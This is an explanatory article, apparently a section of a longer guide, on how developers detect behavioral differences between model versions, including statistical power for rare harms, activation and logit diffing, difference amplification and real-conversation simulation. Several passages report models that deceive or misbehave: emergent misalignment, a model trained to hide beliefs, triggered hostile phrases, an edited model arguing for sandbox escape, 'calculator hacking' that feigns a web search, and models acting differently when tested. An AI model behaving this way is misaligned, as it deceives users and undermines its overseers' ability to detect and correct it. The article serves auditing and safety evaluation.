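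With a tolerance above zero, the division by e^ε reduces the return on every bet, so the gambler makes money only if the difference is larger than ε. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues set ε to the difference that arises when the same model generates text with different sampling settings. They then tested five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on ordinary tasks such as translation and classification. The test detected a change in toxicity in all five, and average toxicity had risen. The most toxic version, which had been fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was even more toxic than a version that its developers had trained to refuse less.

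At two other tolerance settings, the test gave 3 false alarms in 24 runs for one model, more than the intended 5%. This may be chance, since a true rate of 5% would produce three or more about 12% of the time. The researchers also had to estimate the true distance between the models, and an error in that estimate could also cause extra false alarms. Proving that a change is within the tolerance would take an equivalence test, because the absence of an alarm does not prove it.

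The method depends on how well the behavior score measures the behavior. The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, a service that rates text automatically, so a change that this service doesn't register can't affect the bets. No comparably simple score exists for deception. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger.

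### Tests for any change at all

The test in *Model Equality Testing*, from 2024, which checks for any difference between two distributions of answers, needs neither a behavior score nor a description. Its best version compares two answers to the same prompt position by position and counts how many tokens match. If k is the number of matches, the test estimates

distance = average k within the first set + average k within the second set − 2 × average k between the sets

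If both sets come from the same model, answers match as often between the sets as within them, and the distance is zero on average. The tester repeats the calculation on many pairs of sets from the reference model alone to see how large a distance could arise by chance.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after one pass through the data. The prompts were excerpts from Wikipedia, yet the test worked even when the fine-tuning data was all code, which supports the concern that fine-tuning on one subject changes answers on others. The researchers also tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 served something measurably different from the published model.

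This result is nearly useless to a developer who has just updated a model, because the developer already knows that the two distributions differ. The test is more helpful when the model should not have changed. An outside auditor could check whether a company still runs the version it submitted for approval, and a developer who uses a hosted LLM judge could check whether the provider has replaced the model without notice.

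### What access to the model's insides adds

A developer can also compare the two versions' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed 10,000 random web texts to a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated this average difference into the words it most resembles. They also used steering, which adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the activations while the model writes, to exaggerate whatever the training changed.

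One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training data containing only number sequences. The words closest to its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts were unrelated to cats. With steering, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a line about "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how useful these clues from activations are, Minder and colleagues asked GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. When GPT-5 had the clues and could ask both versions of a model five questions, it identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the clues, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models with the clues and 1% without them.

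However, the 91% success rate is a poor guide to what the method would find in a typical release, because these models were trained on one narrow subject and most real updates cover many. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces. The traces of narrow training also faded when the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the data. With equal amounts of both, the average score fell to the level of a failed identification.

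*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with less access to the models. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The researchers ran both versions on ordinary web text and, at each position, listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most after fine-tuning. They used the tokens that appeared most often on these lists as clues. This method found more relevant words than activation differences did at every mixture of narrow training data and web text they tried, including one with twice as much web text as narrow data. GPT-5 also drew better conclusions from the tokens it found.

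Comparing only the models' answers can miss such a change, because a token's score can rise a great deal and still be too low for the model to choose that token. Kocher and colleagues tested a model that others had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs about what AI systems reward, and then to conceal them. In a single pass, they linked tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", which matched a belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate and another about the programming language Kotlin. Spanish and multilingual texts produced words for colors, which matched a belief about Spanish answers.

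The one-third figure is generous, because the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it, and they counted common words such as "math", "population" and "Tech" as matches. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know which subject to ask about, but not that the model now adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. To learn how the behavior has changed, the auditor would still have to choose prompts on that subject and compare answers.

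Comparing token probabilities doesn't always reveal important changes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* looked for the places in answers where the two Gemini releases' next-token probabilities differed most, and had both releases continue from there 20 times. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as the symbols around equations. The comparison used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so it could not have detected a rise in the probability of less likely ones. It is also possible that the releases differed in few other ways.

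Most outside testers can't use these methods because developers rarely share activations or full sets of logits. Developers themselves have both, and two versions of one model usually share a vocabulary, which the logit method requires. It would be sensible for them to run the logit comparison first and use the resulting words to choose additional prompts for a paired comparison.

### Telling versions apart is not the same as judging the risk

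The AUC and d′ in these studies measure how easily a judge can tell two versions apart, which has little to do with how much harm a change could do. In the knowledge-editing results of Pope and colleagues, the description of entertainers turned into political figures had an AUC of 0.877 (d′ of 1.6). Another description was that the edited model more often argued for escaping a sandbox, the closed environment where developers keep an AI system under control. Its AUC was only 0.584 (d′ of 0.3), and it did no better than chance on prompts about other subjects. A developer who read only the clearest differences would miss the sandbox change, though it is the more worrying of the two.

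A description that passes the test may also be partly wrong. Most descriptions combine several claims about tone, content and attitude, and one accurate claim may be enough for the judge to tell the versions apart. When Pope and colleagues shortened the description of the distilled model's answers on narcissism, its AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.746, so some of the details they cut had helped the judge. Before acting on a claim about escape or deception, a developer should test that claim alone, with a directional question about new answers.

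Automated importance ratings are not a safe way to choose which differences to follow up. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, three language models rated how much each difference would matter to a practitioner if it were true, on a scale from 1 to 5. Increased use of tables got a suitably low 1.0. A plain statement that a model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice got only 2.67, while a version of the same finding that mentioned more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences encouraging harmful actions got 4.33. The instructions called for lower ratings for vague or obvious descriptions, which probably explains the 2.67. A developer who followed up only differences rated 3 or higher would have discarded the plain statement about harmful advice.

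People who understand the possible harm therefore need to read the confirmed differences, including the small ones, and decide which need closer testing. The next step for the edited model would be to give it a task in a real sandbox and see whether it tries to escape, since a model that argues for escape in a short answer may never attempt it.

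## Which changes do paired comparisons miss?

Paired comparisons easily miss harmful behavior that appears on few prompts, because the many prompts where nothing changed dilute its effect on the win rate. More comparisons can make the effect detectable, but collecting enough is often prohibitively expensive. Even then, they can't reveal a change that never appears in the answers raters see, or one that raters don't recognize.

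### One harmful answer in a hundred

Suppose the new version answers harmfully on 1% of prompts, the old version never does, and the rater always notices and rejects the harmful answer. On the other prompts the versions are equally good, so each choice is a coin flip. The new version's win rate is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 49.5%

For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5 / 0.005]² ≈ 62,000 comparisons

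About 620 of these pairs contain a harmful answer, and the rater rejects that answer every time. As a result, the new version wins about 310 fewer comparisons. But the number of wins also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 125, so a smaller test would often fail to distinguish this loss from chance.

If the rater reliably calls the other pairs ties, however, five harmful answers are enough for a significant result, because five losses and no wins would happen by chance only 3.1% of the time. A test with 670 pairs has an 80% chance of containing at least five harmful answers.

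Scoring the new version's answers one at a time takes even less work if the tester only wants to know whether the behavior occurs. If 1% of answers are harmful, the chance that 300 answers include at least one harmful one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. But finding one doesn't show that the update caused the behavior. To show that the new version is harmful more often than the old one, the tester has to score about 670 answers from each, the same as in the test with ties.

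If the new version is harmful on only one prompt in 1,000, a forced choice needs 100 times as many comparisons, or 6.2 million. The other two methods need only ten times as much data. Comparisons that allow ties need 6,700 pairs, and seeing at least one harmful answer takes 3,000 answers.

### How false preferences erode the advantage of ties

Raters often name a winner when neither answer is harmful. If h is the share of pairs with a harmful answer and f is the share in which the rater picks a winner between two harmless ones at random, a tester who drops ties needs about

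n = 6.2 × (f + h) / h²

| Harmless pairs with a winner (f) | Pairs needed, harmful on 1% of prompts | Pairs needed, harmful on 0.1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670 | 6,700 |
| 1% | 1,300 | 68,000 |
| 5% | 3,700 | 315,000 |
| 20% | 13,000 | 1.2 million |
| All (forced choice) | 62,000 | 6.2 million |

Paired comparisons lose most of their advantage once false preferences outnumber harmful answers. Usami and colleagues measured a 26% rate of false preferences for one LLM judge. At that rate, detecting harm on 1% of prompts would take about 17,000 pairs.

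The tester should therefore ask raters which answer is more harmful, with "neither" as an option, instead of which is better. Two ordinary answers usually differ in quality, so a rater has reasons to prefer one but few reasons to call either harmful.

Direct scoring also produces false alarms, but they are easier to remove. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 3,000 answers will produce about 30 false flags and three real ones, and a person can read all 33.

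### How common is emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow task, as in the insecure-code experiment of Betley and colleagues. Researchers usually measure it by direct scoring, in which an LLM judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment.

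The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that the 20% rate Betley and colleagues found came from eight questions selected because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% from a GPT-4o trained on secure code. The two models' average alignment scores differed by 32 points on a question about the model's one wish, but by only 2 points on a message from a user who had had enough of her husband.

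Harmless training data can also have this effect. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers to the same eight questions after training on statements of aesthetic or scatological preferences.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers, which is closer to how developers train real models. The models looked almost harmless on the eight questions until the researchers also told them to answer in a format resembling the training data.

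The last column of the table shows how many forced-choice comparisons it would take to detect each rate, assuming the original model never gave misaligned answers and raters always rejected them.

| Training data | Questions | Misaligned answers | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | 8 selected | 20% | 150 |
| Insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | 48 chosen in advance | 6% | 1,700 |
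| Insecure code (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 8 selected | 7.5% | 1,100 |
| Aesthetic preferences (*Position*) | 8 selected | 5.9% | 1,800 |
| Scatological preferences (*Position*) | 8 selected | 4.5% | 3,000 |
| 20% insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | 8 selected | Below 0.4% | More than 380,000 |
| 20% insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | 8 selected, in a format like the training data | 22.3% | 120 |

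Even a rate of zero on these questions doesn't mean that nothing changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately, using 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data and measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

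shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

Averaged over the eight models, the rate on the eight standard questions was 0.00 both after training on insecure code and after training on misaligned mathematics. But discrimination had shifted by 0.18 after the insecure code training, and deception had shifted by 0.31 after the mathematics training.

The standard questions tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much worse at showing which behavior had changed. In 68% of cases where two fine-tuned models had identical rates on these questions, their shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

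Some of these differences may come from chance in training, because Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, three of 12 open models became significantly more misaligned in one training run but not in another. A developer therefore can't assume an update is safe just because a similar one was.

### Amplifying the difference

Instead of collecting more answers, a developer can exaggerate the difference between the versions so that rare behavior becomes common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by the researchers Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, describes a simple way to do this with the two versions' logits, or next-token scores:

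amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

If the update made a token slightly more likely, the amplified model makes it even more likely. The software uses the amplified scores to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When asked an unrelated question about marriage, the model gave a harmful answer roughly once in 10,000 tries. With amplification at α = 0.3, it did so once in 30. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would therefore need about 90 answers instead of 30,000. Across the mixtures they tried, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

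The method can also reveal a change during training before ordinary sampling does. Before a stage of reinforcement learning, a small open model refused a request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 tries. After that stage, it complied once in 100 tries. When the training was only 5% done, ordinary sampling still produced only refusals, but the amplified model complied once in 25 tries.

Amplification finds rare behavior, but Goodfire stresses that it does not measure how often that behavior occurs. An amplified model may do things that the new version would practically never do, so the tester has to confirm any finding on answers the new version gives without amplification. Some of the answers counted as harmful were mild, such as a suggestion to try being friends with the husband before leaving him, so the one-in-30 figure overstates how often the amplified model said something dangerous.

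Kocher and colleagues also note that if the update raised the score of a very unlikely word, amplifying the change enough to make that word appear may make the text incoherent. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) develops a related form of amplification and a second method that keeps only the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights.

### Forecasting failures from repeated answers

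Sampling many answers to each prompt shows whether failures are concentrated on a few prompts and can help predict failures on untested prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They find that the riskiest prompt's score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit this line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

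For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails 0.01% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time. The line predicts a failure rate of about 0.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That precision is enough to show whether a danger deserves attention, but not to certify that a model is safe. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in real use. Estimating very small probabilities by sampling requires many samples, so in most of the experiments the researchers calculated the probability of a particular harmful text from the model's token probabilities.

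### Prompts the test leaves out

If an update changes answers about medication and no test prompt mentions medication, more comparisons on the same prompts will not reveal the change, because the prompts do not represent real use.

One remedy is to test on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new version write the next answer. An LLM judge then checked every answer for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a behavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Testing on prompts that OpenAI had selected for their difficulty predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13.

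The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers but the real rate was 35.2, probably because the test software did not fully match the real product. Even at the higher rate, a forced-choice comparison with a version that never did this would need about 50 million pairs to detect the difference.

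Outside testers don't have these private conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) obtained useful estimates from about 100,000 conversations in the public WildChat collection (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). A sample that large has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of answers. For three recent OpenAI models, the estimated rates were on average within a factor of about three of the real ones.

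Real conversations are still a poor way to find the rarest dangers. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. For a danger that the developer can name, targeted prompts work better because they can raise the failure rate from one in a million to a level that a small test can detect.

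### Long conversations and tasks

Comparisons of single answers assume that the first answer is a good guide to the hundredth. This can fail in two ways.

First, small risks add up over long tasks. If a model has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, a 500-step task has a 39% chance of including at least one harmful step. A large enough test of single steps could still detect this risk. But if the risk appears only after many steps, for instance because the model loses track of an early instruction, comparing first answers will not reveal it, no matter how many are compared.

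Second, a sequence of steps may be harmful even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its existing evaluations had missed.

To catch changes that single responses don't show, testers can run whole conversations or tasks and have a rater or an automated monitor review them from beginning to end. Each comparison then takes far more resources. The two versions also soon face different situations because their earlier actions differ, which loses some of the precision of matched prompts. It therefore makes more sense to score each episode for specific failures than to ask which one was better.

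Williams and colleagues used real conversations, many of which already contained several turns. In preliminary experiments, they saw no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, so longer simulations may not be worth running for ordinary chat failures. However, the earlier answers came from the old model, so a problem that builds up through the new version's own answers would not appear.

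Behavior is harder to test in tasks that use tools. In the study by Sheahan and Carroll, errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely tied to such tasks than for the other behaviors. About two-thirds of the study's conversations contained at most two user messages, so they were a poor substitute for long tasks.

A realistic test has to reproduce files, programs and network services without letting an unreleased model damage real ones. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tool responses in coding tasks, then asked a second model which of two runs was real. The second model picked the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from chance, when the imitating model could consult the original task record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services. Without these aids, that figure fell to 11.6%.

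### Errors the rater cannot recognize

The calculation for the 1% case assumes that raters notice every harmful answer. If they notice only half, a forced-choice test needs four times as many comparisons, about 247,000, and a test with reliable ties needs twice as many. If they never notice, the win rate stays at 50% however many votes the tester collects, though it may rise if raters like whatever accompanies the error.

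Expert raters can help with errors in medicine, law or code, because they can spot a wrong dose or an insecure function that looks fine to others. When a question has a correct answer, scoring against that answer is even more reliable. Domingues and colleagues did this for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination. They also measured changes in general ability, since fine-tuning can make a model give more wrong answers just by making it less capable.

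Sometimes the answer doesn't contain the evidence a rater needs. For example, a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning expressed doubt. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their LLM judge, prediction errors for concealed uncertainty became about three times larger, while the average error across all types of misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Giving the rater the reasoning and a record of the model's tool use addresses this problem, but Williams and colleagues warn that it may stop working if future models reason less openly.

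LLM judges add their own errors. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two models score the same 100 texts for alignment, the models' scores agreed only moderately (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). Domingues and colleagues combined two judges from different families to reduce such errors, but only one person checked the judges' scores.

### Hidden conditions

Some models misbehave only when a prompt shares a feature with part of their training data.

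Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but gave some when the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea. It scored as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. In another experiment, a model trained on insecure code was fine-tuned on up to 10,000 examples of good behavior. This eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions, but not to prompts that resembled the code training.

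If such a feature occurs in one prompt in 10,000 and causes a harmful answer a quarter of the time, a tester would have to score about 120,000 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing one case. If every prompt contained the feature, 11 answers would be enough. Developers have an advantage in writing such prompts because they know what they trained on. They can rewrite standard questions to match the subject and format of each part of the training data, including the parts they consider harmless.

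A paired comparison can miss a behavior that someone deliberately planted to appear only under a condition the developer doesn't know about. Access to the model's internals may help, since the change can leave faint traces even when the condition is absent. Goodfire tested a model trained to repeat a hostile phrase when a certain marker appeared in the prompt. The phrase also appeared in one in 5,000 answers to prompts without the marker, and amplifying the difference between the model versions raised this to one in 50. More careful training might leave no such trace.

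A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that someone is testing it, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use.

### Why comparisons are still useful for deciding what to examine

Direct scoring and targeted prompts require the tester to know what to look for. Comparing two versions can also suggest risks nobody has thought of, which is the aim of the method in Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). The tester can concentrate only on what changed.

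Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) describes a version of this search that doesn't depend on a fixed set of prompts. A language model sends prompts to both models being compared, reads up to five answers from each, and writes new prompts to test for possible differences, for up to ten rounds. This method found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro added them only when the user mentioned self-harm.

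The researchers also tested whether the investigator needed both models. They changed a model's behavior slightly under certain conditions, for example by making answers about 10% longer, and gave a second investigator access only to the changed model. The investigator that could compare the two versions almost always did better, since a 10% increase in length is hard to notice without the original answers.

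The search can also miss changes. In the Gemma model described earlier, the investigator missed the hidden assumption that the user is a woman, though it found that the model was less likely to say it was an AI when safety was at stake. The investigator was generally better at identifying what had changed than when it happened. If it reports a worrying difference, the tester still has to find out which prompts cause the difference and score enough answers to those prompts to measure how often it occurs.

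Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures will appear only after release, because no test covers the full range of real use. Developers can turn these failures into targeted tests for the next update and check the old version to see whether the problem is new.
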